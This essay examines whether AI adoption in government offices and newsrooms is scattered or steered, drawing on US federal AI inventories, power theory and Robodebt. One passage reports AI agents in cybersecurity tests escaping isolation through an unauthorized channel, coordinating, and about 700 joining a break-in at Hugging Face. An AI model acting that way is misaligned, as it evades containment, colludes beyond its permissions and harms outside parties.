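The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor think people who see rapid adoption confuse access with use. Most American doctors say they use AI, for instance, but this includes transcribing dictated notes, and the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Similarly, far more of the federal judges have tried AI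 than use it daily.

The claim about speed therefore holds fairly well for whole organizations and less well for the individuals inside them. Individuals may matter more for safety. A law clerk who uses a chatbot twice a year can still put an invented quotation into a court order, and the error would not appear in productivity figures. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan accept a version of this point about attackers, who can do harm without slow organizational change. Careless users can also do harm without it.

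They also say when their forecast would fail. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless there is a break with the past, for instance through AI systems that improve themselves. In their 2025 guide, he and Kapoor had already conceded that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organization that will, among other things, measure how close self-improvement is. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced, which suggests that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

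### The cost of steering badly

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build *resilience*, the capacity to withstand damage and keep working. This would mean early-warning systems, mandatory reports when AI systems fail, protection for whistleblowers, competition among suppliers, and several regulators instead of one. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) also argues for resilience, as part of a competitive national AI strategy.

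They oppose the alternative, *nonproliferation*, which limits who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download. Nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint, and competitors can match the leading models within months. If the chokepoint fails, a society that relied on it has few other protections. Restricting supply would also make more applications depend on the same few models, so one attack could affect many of them. In the 2000s, worms could spread across the world's computers because so many ran Microsoft Windows.

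A central authority can also make the wrong choice for everyone. New York City gave businesses an official chatbot that told them to break the law. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing officials a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and later executive action undid these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Officials in the 1990s could see what criminals might do with encryption but could not know how much commerce would come to depend on it.

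Waiting also has drawbacks. As examples, Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. If a chatbot is as accurate as the best one the Los Angeles caseworkers saw, an agency that holds it back for a year gives up a large gain in correct answers. An official delay also doesn't stop people from using AI. Many already ask chatbots about tax and welfare rules because governments offer nothing comparable.

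In *Reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation at Shopify*, the software engineer Kent Beck argues that gradual uptake protects a group from hidden flaws in a new idea, because some members find them before everyone depends on it. Gradual uptake also sometimes delays a good idea or lets a worse one win. Beck's example is the videotape format VHS, which he calls "the price you pay for avoiding disaster".

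None of this counts against regulation itself. Narayanan and Kapoor credit regulators with ending races to cut corners on safety in industries such as meatpacking and steamboats, and a legal scholar notes in a Jotwell review that their argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. The bigger weakness is that a country could easily get scattered adoption without resilience. In the reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires many public bodies to act together and that the US government is bad at this.

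### What the argument needs

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 benefits offices each need an AI tool and that any tool has a 10% chance of a serious hidden fault. If one body chooses a single tool for all 50, there is a 90% chance that no office has a faulty tool and a 10% chance that every office does. If each office chooses a different tool, a few will almost certainly have faulty ones, but the chance that all 50 will is practically zero. The average number of offices with a faulty tool is five either way, so scattering the choice guards against a failure across all 50 but does not reduce the average harm.

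A central body could also afford better testing. Suppose this cuts the chance of a fault from 10% to 4%, but a mistake made for all 50 offices takes five years to undo. The expected harm is then 0.04 × 50 × 5 = 10 office-years of bad service. If separate offices drop a faulty tool after one year, their expected harm is 0.1 × 50 × 1 = 5 office-years. If they also take five years, it is 25 office-years, and the central body is the better choice.

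For scattered adoption to be safer, then, the trials must be independent, adopters must notice failures, and adopters must be able to stop.

**Independence.** Algorithmic monoculture directly threatens the safeguard. If the 50 offices buy 50 products built on the same model, they face the all-or-nothing gamble again, even though nobody decided to take it. Törnberg (2026) makes the same point about AI agents in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, arguing that agreement among agents that share a model is weak evidence that they are right. Törnberg suggests choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each one's judgment before it sees the others'.

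Keeping trials separate can be hard even when someone is trying to. Törnberg recounts that in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests were supposed to work in isolation, but they found an unauthorized channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn about the tests. Offices don't behave like this, but they do copy one another and buy from the same suppliers, so their choices may not be independent either.

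Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with social media. After a crash, people know which company's car it was. The company Cruise lost its license, which Narayanan and Kapoor think was a large part of why it fell behind its more cautious rival, Waymo. The harms blamed on social media feeds are much harder to trace to a product. Researchers still dispute them, and regulators have been slow to act.

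Scattered use of AI produces failures of both kinds. A lawyer who receives a court order with an invented quotation has a client, a deadline and good reason to look it up. An applicant wrongly refused food aid may go home without contesting the decision. Courts are therefore a favorable place to test whether adopters notice failures, and good results there would not carry over to a benefits office. Adopters also have to tell each other about the failures they find, because if one office drops a faulty tool and tells nobody, the next can buy it.

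*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models what happens when people hand decisions to a center they can leave. Members of a group share a fixed cost, and the center can exploit a member for private gain. A member who notices may leave, which raises the center's own share of the cost. If the cost is 100, losing one member of a group of five raises each share from 20 to 25. In a group of 50, it raises each share from 2 to about 2.04, which does little to deter the center. A larger group therefore lowers each member's share but also weakens the threat of leaving.

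The threat of leaving works only up to a certain group size, which depends on how easily members notice exploitation and leave. Suppose the center gains 1 per round from exploiting a member, and there is a 90% chance after each round that the arrangement continues. If members can leave after one round, and exploited members always do, the formula from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gives a limit of 30 members. If only half of the exploited members notice and leave, the limit falls to 21. If they always leave but are committed for five rounds at a time, it falls to 12. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that audits, legal penalties or members leaving together could stop the center of a larger group from exploiting its members. When they ran the game with 30 AI agents, groups grew, centers exploited their members, members left, and new groups formed.

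A supplier with thousands of customers on long contracts is far beyond these limits, though real suppliers also have reputations to lose. The practical question for adopters is how hard it is to leave. Newsrooms that compete for readers offer some evidence on this, as does the US government's attempt in 2026 to stop using a single supplier.

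## The view that someone does decide

Kahn blamed the loss of Ithaca's trains on thousands of small choices, but other people made large ones. The railroad's managers closed the line, and officials had spent public money on the roads that drew its passengers away. Travelers could choose only among the options these people left them. Supporters of a third view think AI adoption works the same way. The caseworker and the editor do choose, but only among options set by a supplier, an owner or a minister. On this view, saying that nobody decided the outcome excuses those people and suggests that anyone who wants a different outcome has nobody to ask for it.

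### Questions that never come up

Around 1960, American scholars had a similar argument about who ran their towns. Sociologists tended to find that a small elite did, while political scientists tended to find power spread among many groups. Robert Dahl, one of the political scientists, studied New Haven, Connecticut, by looking at who got their way on particular decisions. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this method misses a second kind of power, the ability to keep an issue from coming up at all. When someone uses it successfully, nobody makes a decision on the issue, so a researcher who studies decisions won't see it.

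Bachrach and Baratz reread one of Dahl's cases. A citizens' commission in New Haven had neither proposed policies nor vetoed any of the mayor's, and Dahl concluded that it had almost no power. They thought it could equally have been so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would dislike. They added that people can dominate a town without being aware of it, if nobody has seriously challenged them.

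A benefits office could spend months comparing AI assistants on accuracy, price and privacy without anyone proposing to hire two more caseworkers instead. The staff would know that the finance ministry would refuse, so they would not ask, and nobody would have to veto the hiring.

In a follow-up paper, *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) warned that if having any effect counts as having power, power will always appear widely shared. A farmer who sells 0.001% of the wheat supply has some effect on the price of wheat, just as General Motors has some effect on the price of cars. A survey of AI adoption can make the same mistake by counting 10,000 clerks and one supplier as 10,001 participants.

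The argument is hard to test. Geoffrey Debnam objected in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) that it did not help anyone do empirical research. The commission's silence fits both readings, and if every quiet committee is evidence of hidden power, no evidence could count against the theory. Someone who claims that a supplier or minister decided the outcome therefore needs more evidence than the lack of objections.

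### Choosing the direction of a technology

Langdon Winner, a political theorist, argued in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980) that the design of a machine can settle a political question. His most famous example, which historians have disputed, is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways, which he said Robert Moses built to keep out buses and the poor and Black passengers who rode them. His account of the mechanical tomato harvester is more useful here because he did not think anyone had plotted the outcome. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, which was expensive and suited large farms. Between the early 1960s and 1973, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 to about 600. Each farmer who bought a harvester probably made a sensible purchase, but the university had chosen which kind of farm to build a machine for.

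Suppliers of AI tools make choices of this kind. A company could sell benefits offices a tool that writes the decision and asks a clerk to approve it, or it could use the same model to build a tool that reads the clerk's decision and points out possible errors. An office using the first tool would gradually stop needing the clerk's skill, while the second tool would be of little use without it. An office that buys whichever tool is on sale has decided to use AI, but it hasn't decided whether it will still need its clerks' skill.

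The economists Acemoglu and Johnson make the broadest case that people with power choose the direction of technology in *Power and Progress* (2023). They deny that new machines eventually benefit everyone. According to MIT's summary of the book, the first hundred years of industrialization in England left working people's incomes stagnant. A review from the Independent Institute describes two conditions for workers to share in the gains: a technology has to raise what an additional worker can produce, and workers need enough bargaining power to claim part of the increase. The first condition depends partly on what the technology's backers want it to do.

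One of their examples is Ferdinand de Lesseps, who led the building of the Suez Canal and then insisted on his own plan for a canal across Panama, which failed disastrously. His case shows how much one man's vision can influence the use of other people's money. It also shows a limit, since he could choose the plan but couldn't make it succeed.

A Cato Institute review objects that Acemoglu and Johnson define power too broadly, as the ability to achieve one's objectives, so that persuading people counts. The objection has some force, because if persuasion is power, then anyone whose idea catches on has "decided" what other people do. Bachrach and Baratz defined power more narrowly, as requiring a conflict in which the weaker party gives in for fear of losing something it values more. They called changing someone's mind without such a threat *influence*. By their definitions, an AI executive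 who convinces a minister that automation is inevitable has influence over the minister, who exercises power over the caseworkers by then cutting the staff budget.

### How a few bodies shape many choices

The most direct way to decide that others will use AI is to tell them to. In 2025 the chief executive of Shopify, a Canadian software company, told staff that he expected all of them to use AI, and that teams asking for more people must first show why AI could not do the work. The US government's push for AI in its agencies and newspaper owners' orders to their editors are other examples. These instructions vary in force, but they are easy to trace because someone has to issue them.

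A budget cut can have the same effect without mentioning AI. Suppose ten caseworkers handle 400 cases a week, spending an hour on each, and the legislature cuts the office to seven. Each caseworker now has about 57 cases and the same 40-hour week, so some let a chatbot read the files. Anyone who later looks for who decided to use the chatbot will trace it to the caseworkers, although the legislature left them almost no other choice.

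Suppliers can use pricing to influence which AI assistant an office adopts. Suppose an office of 200 people already pays for a software package, and the supplier adds an AI assistant at no extra charge. A rival's assistant costs $8 per person per month, or $19,200 a year. Even if the rival's assistant is worth $5 more per person per month, the office should keep the one it has. If the supplier sold its own assistant separately for $8, the same office should buy the rival's. The manager chooses sensibly in both cases, but the supplier's pricing determines which choice is sensible. Switching also costs money, because the office would have to retrain staff, move its data and reconnect its other systems.

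Default settings are the hardest route to notice. If an AI summary appears at the top of every long document, a law clerk will read it unless they look for the setting that turns it off. Bachrach and Baratz would probably have called this *manipulation*, in which people comply without recognizing the source or exact nature of what someone wants from them. A default is not always sinister, because every program has to open in some state, but the company that sets it makes one choice that affects a great many users.

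### How few suppliers there are

Some of the best recent evidence on the number of desks comes from the United Kingdom, where the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the competition regulator, opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software in May 2026. The CMA put the software's commercial users at more than 15 million. About 34 million people in the UK have jobs, so if each user is one worker, a single company supplies software to more than two fifths of them.

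*UK regulator targets Microsoft's business software over competition concerns* (The News International, 2026) reports that in October the regulator found Microsoft has strong positions in five kinds of software. These are operating systems for personal computers, office applications, security software, operating systems for servers, and databases. More than a million British businesses and public bodies use these products, according to *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (Salvador, 2026). The regulator has proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the regulator write rules for that company alone. The rules might cover how Microsoft bundles its products and whether customers can use other AI tools alongside or instead of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

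The proposal is provisional, and the status would not mean that Microsoft had done anything wrong. Microsoft disputes the assessment and says that customers can use Copilot with competing services. The regulator has until 13 February 2027 to decide, according to the CMA's *Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026). *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes another CMA investigation, into whether Microsoft misled customers when it added Copilot to their Microsoft 365 subscriptions and raised the price. The regulator suspects that Microsoft obscured a cheaper plan without Copilot. That case concerns personal and family subscriptions, but it involves the same combination of bundling and pricing.

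The 15 million are users of Microsoft's software in general, not necessarily of Copilot. The figure indicates how many people one company could reach by changing a setting. There may also be fewer independent suppliers than products, because one company's tool often runs on another's model. Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models, for instance, so an office that left ChatGPT for Copilot could have ended up with the same model.

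### The problem of many hands

Even if a supplier set the default and a legislature cut the budget, many other people contributed to the result. Suppose an AI tool wrongly ends a woman's food aid, and four people involved can each blame the other three. An engineer shipped a tool that misreads irregular pay, a purchasing officer bought it without a review, a manager halved the time allowed for each case, and a clerk clicked "approve".

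The political philosopher Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He rejected the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top, even if they knew nothing about it, and blaming everyone equally, however much each person did.

Thompson preferred to ask about each person separately, and *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) explains how. People are responsible for an outcome to the extent that they helped to cause it and could have acted otherwise. Normally, someone is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without them. But the clerk may say that the colleague at the next desk would have approved the case too. If that excuses the clerk, it also excuses the colleague and, in turn, everyone else in the office, so nobody is responsible for something that people plainly did. Thompson therefore counts an act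 as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had nobody else been about to do the same, which makes the clerk's approval a cause.

He is just as strict about the excuses of ignorance and compulsion. To be responsible, the manager only had to foresee that hurried staff miss errors, not this woman's case in particular. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked the choices they had. A clerk with 57 cases can't read every file properly but can report that the files aren't being read properly.

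The philosophers Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think Thompson overstated the difficulty. They argue that people who find shortfalls of responsibility in joint action conclude this too quickly, mostly because of how they look for responsibility.

Thompson himself believes that after a large oil spill, one could blame every careless worker and executive in proportion to their faults and still not account for all the damage. He proposes appointing particular people to monitor and correct how an organization works, so that someone will have to answer for it if the organization fails again. These overseers need to be independent, but they also need the inside knowledge that comes from being close to the people they oversee, and that closeness makes it harder to stay independent.

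Appointing an overseer suits a single agency better than a whole country's use of AI. An agency has a head who can make the appointment, but nobody employs all of a country's caseworkers, editors and law clerks. The nearest equivalent would be to make someone responsible for monitoring the decisions that a few people make for many, such as a supplier's choice of default settings or a legislature's staffing budget.

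### Whether the deciders can decide

Suppliers, owners and ministers can reasonably reply that they face competition too. A supplier that switches off its assistant may lose customers to one that doesn't. An owner who forbids AI may be undercut by rivals, and a minister who hires more caseworkers has to find the money. On this account, they face the same problem as the 21 newspapers.

The number of players at that level does matter, though. In the newspaper example, a paper that adopted the tool gained 10 units and each of the others lost 1. If one company owned 12 of the 21 papers, each adoption would gain it 10 units but lose it 11 on its other papers, so it would hold back. A company with ten papers would lose only 9 on the others and would adopt. Concentrated ownership can thus solve the problem Kahn described for the owner's own papers, but the owner still wouldn't take the readers'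 losses into account.

One test of whether someone decides an outcome is whether one named body, acting alone, could change the total. Applying the test means naming the body and an action within its present powers that it could realistically take, then estimating the total after everyone else has reacted. Suppose 800 of 1,000 offices use an AI assistant, 600 of them supplier A's and 200 a rival's. Supplier A switches its assistant off for any office that doesn't ask to keep it. If 250 offices ask, 100 buy the rival's and 250 go without, the total falls from 800 to 550, so A passes the test. Suppose instead that ten suppliers have 80 offices each. If one of them withdraws its assistant entirely and 72 of its offices go to another supplier, the total falls only from 800 to 792, so that supplier fails the test.

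The test avoids Debnam's objection because it doesn't require anyone to detect a question that never came up. Its weakness is that the reactions are guesses until a body acts. More than one body can pass, since a regulator might be able to change the defaults if the supplier will not. A body that fails the test can still be at fault. The clerk in the food-aid case couldn't have changed the total but is still answerable for clicking "approve".

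The answer also depends on which total one means. If supplier A replaced the model inside its assistant, 800 offices would still be using AI, but 600 of them would start making different mistakes.

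## Government offices: how separate are the choices?

If anyone decides how much AI an institution will use, they ought to be easiest to find in a government. Agencies have heads, budgets and chains of command, and most US agencies must publish a yearly list of their AI uses.

In government offices, "adoption" can mean giving officials an AI tool or using that tool on a particular case, and different people control these two steps. As a result, three predictions about adoption are each partly right. People who worry about the combined effect of small choices would expect officials to take up chatbots individually, for decent reasons, until use is widespread and no one can say how widespread. Defenders of decentralized adoption would expect offices to try different tools, drop the poor ones and tell other offices what happened. People who think someone does decide the outcome would expect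 use to jump when the White House gives an order or a supplier cuts its price, and would expect most offices to end up with the same few products.

### What a caseworker can decide alone

The political scientist Michael Lipsky explained in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) why orders from the top only partly determine what a public agency does. Employees who deal directly with the public, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers, have to use judgment because their rules are numerous, sometimes contradict one another and never fit every case. They also have more clients than they can serve properly, so they ration their time, sort people into types and settle into routines. Lipsky argued that these workers' routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

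Staff can easily start using a chatbot for this kind of work without any decision by the agency. Suppose a manual tells a benefits clerk to assess a client's usual income and send a decision letter within ten days, but not how to read the file or draft the letter. Last year she copied a colleague's template, and nobody thought that needed approval. This year she uses a chatbot. As Gallup notes, generative AI tools cost little and take little special training, unlike earlier digital tools, so she doesn't need a budget or a course. Her supervisor sees a letter that looks like any other.

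But the chatbot may matter more than the template did. Lipsky's workers used different shortcuts, so a client one clerk refused might do better with another. If 40 clerks ask the same chatbot how to treat seasonal earnings, most will probably get the same reading of the rule. That reading then works as the office's policy, although nobody with authority wrote it.

Computers can also take discretion away from clerks. "From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies" (2002), by Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, used Dutch student grants and speeding fines to argue that automation had moved discretion from the people who met clients to the people who designed the systems. An agency can do the same with AI by building it into the software that handles every case. Officials can't ignore a score displayed beside a client's name as easily as they can ignore an AI tool in a separate browser tab.

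### What the US inventory counts

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) compiles the yearly list, called the use case inventory, from agencies' reports. A *use case* is one purpose for which an agency develops, buys or uses AI, so a transcription tool counts once however many people use it.

Fifty-six agencies submitted 3,611 AI uses for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. They classed 445 of these as *high-impact*, which broadly means that the AI's output is the main basis for a decision with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts only 41 agencies with uses to report, and some of the other 15 may have reported that they had none.

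The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to report to the inventory. Defense officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, that the department had 378 uses as of February 2026, according to its October report on the department, *Artificial Intelligence*. The inventory also leaves out most basic research and, as Brookings points out, anything deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body the Trump administration set up in 2025.

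Much of what agencies report isn't running yet. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from OMB's file, lists 1,479 uses being developed or purchased, 440 pilots, 1,040 in full operation and 314 that agencies have retired. This looks much like the slow, reversible uptake that defenders of scattered adoption describe. But an agency may retire a tool because the money ran out, and the next agency can learn from the decision only if it knows the reason.

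The inventory offers little help. Brookings finds that it lacks some of the required information about how agencies limit the risks for more than 85% of the high-impact uses in full operation. AI Analytics counts only 16 of the 445 uses for which agencies report an established way to appeal. Agencies left the field blank for most of the others, which doesn't prove that no appeal exists.

The inventory's most serious gap, for the question of separate choices, is that agencies may report common uses once for all their offices. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists 20 such uses, including drafting documents, summarizing long reports, writing code and sorting email. OMB reasonably considers it impracticable to list every instance. But a chatbot that 10,000 employees use to draft letters can then take up one line, the same as a pilot run by three people.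 A clerk's own use of a chatbot in her browser, if reported at all, is included in that line. The inventory therefore measures centrally approved projects fairly well but hardly measures individual uptake.

### Growth of 105%, 69% or 51%

Reports of how fast federal AI use grew in 2025 differ widely, mostly because they start from different figures for 2024. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) showed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies on December 17, 2024, the day after submissions were due. Late entries later raised the total to 2,133 uses from 41 agencies, the figure in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*. Government Executive measured growth from the early count. Brookings used the later one, as did FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, and this is the fairer comparison.

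| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 count | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105.5% |
| Later 2024 count | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69.3% |
| Later 2024 count, without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 50.6% |

NASA's listed AI uses rose from 18 to 425 in a year. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much. NASA had started listing research and development work that it previously left out. That reporting change accounts for 407 of the 1,478 added uses, more than a quarter, and made science the most common category in the whole inventory.

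Even the 51% figure is uncertain. The Department of Energy's list grew by 330%, and the department had attributed an earlier jump to a clarification of what counted as research. When FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, whether the overall rise came from better reporting or new uses, she answered, "It's probably both and also NASA." The count has clearly risen, but it doesn't show how much faster AI is spreading among officials.

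### Gaps that have lasted

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that 15 of 20 agencies had submitted incomplete or inaccurate data for the early inventories. Some did not say whether a use was in operation or only planned, and two had listed items that they later decided were not AI.

The gaps persist in at least some agencies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March report on the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), found 126 active uses in the tax agency's internal inventory as of June 2025. More than a quarter had no explanation of how the agency would benefit. The inventory omitted several AI tools that, according to IRS officials, contractors were providing to help build criminal cases. Some uses were also added very late. Work on a system to identify employees who might be insider threats began in November 2022, but the system did not enter the inventory until June 2025.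 Of the 126 uses, 65 were too sensitive to publish or were exempt as research, so about half were not made public.

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to and supports small firms, published its first inventory in March 2026, though the requirement dates from 2020. Officials told GAO that they couldn't work out why the agency hadn't published earlier ones. In September the agency's inspector general found a pilot missing from the new list, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency had signed a $300,000 contract with the data company Palantir for the pilot, which looks for fraud in pandemic loans. The pilot could flag a business owner's loan as fraudulent, and the inspector general considered it high-impact, but managers did not.

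Other agencies seem to have done better. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that GAO found the required information in the Department of Homeland Security's latest AI inventory, though this finding does not cover whether the tools work.

Missing entries are partly due to ordinary administrative failure, but they also show how much discretion each office has. Brookings found that two Justice Department offices listed what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one called it high-impact. Both offices were working from the same definition, and the label affects which safeguards the tool needs.

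### The push from the top

Agencies' choices look much less separate at the level of central policy. In April 2025 OMB directed agencies to adopt AI faster in a memorandum titled "Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust". The memorandum kept many of the Biden administration's structures, including a chief AI officer in each agency, and gave agencies until April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards to high-impact uses. According to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), it kept appeals and human oversight but dropped an earlier requirement to tell people that an agency had used AI on them and to let them opt out. That weakens the case for scattered adoption as a safeguard, because people who don't know that AI was involved are less likely to notice that it went wrong.

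Cheap tools followed within months. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced deals with the largest AI companies. OpenAI offered ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year, Anthropic offered Claude at the same price, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents. In the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, a low price lets a purchase skip most of the review. Price was no longer a reason for federal agencies to hesitate, though they still have their own security checks.

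In April 2026, Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies reported in 2025 that they had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to FedScoop. OMB gave the instruction, GSA made the deals and a few suppliers set the price, so the rollout came from identifiable organizations rather than from thousands of clerks.

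The same names also appear in individual projects. Agencies listed Microsoft's Copilot as the software behind 102 uses and Claude behind 25, according to Government Executive. These are small shares of the 3,611 uses in the inventory, but most entries don't describe how the agency developed the use. Brookings finds that contractors were involved in about 63% of the roughly 1,600 that do, and in 72% of those in full operation. Agencies often build a prototype themselves, then turn to a company when the tool is needed for daily use.

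An order to adopt AI does not guarantee that anyone will use it, however. Brookings interviewed current and former federal technologists, and several said their pilots had succeeded because a supervisor explicitly let them experiment. White House directives had provided cover. This suggests that the memorandum worked partly as permission, which some offices used and others ignored.

A central body can also withdraw permission to use AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2026 report on small-business programs, describes how the SBA paused all its AI use in March 2025 to check it against new executive orders. The pause was still in force in April 2026, except for seven pilot or pre-pilot projects. Clerks acting individually could not have imposed such a pause. Its effect on their own habits is harder to know, because an agency can switch off its systems but not its employees' phones.

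The $1 deal with OpenAI ran out at the end of September 2026. Will (2026), in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, reports that agencies now pay for what they use, at half the usual price, until December 31, 2028. OpenAI also waives a license fee of $15 per user per month, or $1.8 million a year for an agency with 10,000 users. When GSA announced the deal on September 10, it had not announced a renewal for Gemini or Claude. The administration had already ordered agencies to stop using Claude.

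Charging by use gives finance officers a reason to track how much officials use AI. Under a flat $1 fee, one more summary cost the agency nothing, so they had no reason to ask how many there were. Now each summary adds a little to the bill, and the people who run budgets may come to know more about officials' use of AI than the people who run the inventory.

### What officials say they do

Surveys of officials give a better picture of individual AI use, such as in a browser tab, than an inventory can. In New Zealand, the Public Service Commission's 2025 census of public servants found that a third of participants had ever used AI for work and 14% used it regularly. The country has roughly 60,000 public servants, so if the participants were typical, more than 8,000 people were regular users. In a 2026 survey of agencies, Digital.govt.nz reports 167 uses in operation, three times the earlier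 figure. The two numbers don't conflict, since one approved tool can serve thousands of people, but readers can learn almost nothing from the list of 167 about what those people do with it.

The Public Service Association, a New Zealand union, surveyed 900 of its members about their use of AI. According to the NZ Herald, 94% said their use of AI was their own initiative and not a required part of a work process. Only 12% of those using it had received training, and 58% had not been told what information they must keep off public tools such as ChatGPT.

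The 94% doesn't measure unapproved use, because an official can freely choose to use a tool that the agency bought and encourages people to try. Members with strong feelings about AI may also have been more likely to answer. The figures do show a large middle ground in which nobody has approved or forbidden anything. If a manager has never said which information is off limits, an employee who pastes a client's file into an AI tool hasn't knowingly broken a rule.

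The European Commission's *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026) describes civil servants experimenting with commercial tools outside official channels, a practice known as *shadow AI*. They saved time but worried about unclear rules and about losing their own skills. The study is based on 31 interviews in eight administrations, so it shows that the practice exists but not how common it is.

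Surveys also disagree about ordinary use. ITIF (2026) announced a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, in which more than 70% used AI. The census in New Zealand, which was not among the ten, found less than half that share. National differences, the wording of the question and the choice of respondents could each explain much of the gap. A government that wanted to govern total use would first have to work out which figure is closer to its own.

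### Robodebt and a thousand small mistakes

Australia's Robodebt scheme began with a proposal that officials put to a minister in early 2015. The welfare agency wanted to recover overpaid benefits by comparing the income people had declared with tax office records. But the records showed yearly income, while benefits depended on income in each fortnight. The scheme's software spread the yearly figure evenly across the fortnights, treated any mismatch as a possible debt and left the recipient to prove otherwise.

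A person might earn A$26,000 in six months of work, then spend six months on benefits and truthfully declare no income. Averaging her income over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 each, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 each fortnight she was on benefits. Staff had previously checked such mismatches, for instance by asking employers for records. The scheme removed most of that checking, and with it the discretion that Lipsky described. The software did simple arithmetic and was unrelated to today's AI models.

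In November 2019 the government conceded in court that the debt of one recipient, Deanna Amato, was unlawful. It had calculated the other debts in the same way, so they were unlawful too. In total, it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.8 billion from more than 400,000 people. A royal commission led by a former judge, Catherine Holmes, had access to the original proposal, the legal advice and the cabinet papers, and reported in 2023. It found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the scheme to cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed new legislation. Morrison rejects the finding. The commission also criticized senior officials by name.

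Now suppose that 1,000 clerks use chatbots on their own initiative, and that each clerk wrongly cuts off one client's benefits as a result. Each letter looks like an ordinary clerical error. Some of the conversations are on personal phones, and no shared formula produced the mistakes, so a client who wins an appeal proves nothing about the other 999 cases. An inquiry could interview all the clerks and learn that they were behind with their work. It could also find out who handed over the tools without training, or who cut the staff, and those people would bear some responsibility. But it couldn't trace one client's lost benefits to a decision they signed, as Holmes could trace a debt letter to a budget proposal.

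Defenders of scattered adoption can reasonably reply that 1,000 wronged clients are far fewer than 400,000, but their argument depends on the clerks' mistakes being separate. Separate mistakes would never have produced Robodebt. If most of the clerks ask the same model, and it gets the rule on seasonal earnings wrong, the harm could approach the scale of a central scheme without leaving the central file that allowed the royal commission to say who was responsible.

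### What would show whether the choices are separate

Monthly records of how many people in each office use a tool, from before and after an order or a price change, would help a lot in showing how separate the offices' choices are, which a yearly list of projects can't settle. Suppose that 30% of staff used a chatbot every week before the $1 offers, and that a year later the figure is 60% in agencies that accepted an offer and 40% in those that didn't. Of the 30-point rise in agencies that accepted, 10 points would seem to come from staff acting by themselves and 20 from the offer. But keen agencies probably signed up first, which would make the offer's effect look larger than it was.

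The price change in autumn 2026 is a cleaner test because it reached keen and reluctant agencies on the same date. If weekly use drops once the bills arrive, whoever set the price had more influence over use than staff realized. If officials keep using the tools at the same rate, or switch to free versions on their phones, they are choosing to use AI themselves. Researchers could also survey SBA employees confidentially about what they did during the pause.

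Auditors would also need to test whether choices that officials make separately have separate effects. They could give the same 200 closed benefit cases, with known correct answers, to ten offices that use AI and ten that don't, and record which cases each office gets wrong. If the offices with AI make fewer mistakes but make them on the same cases, the clients in those cases face something close to a single decision, whichever official uses the AI.

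## Newsrooms: can an outlet refuse?

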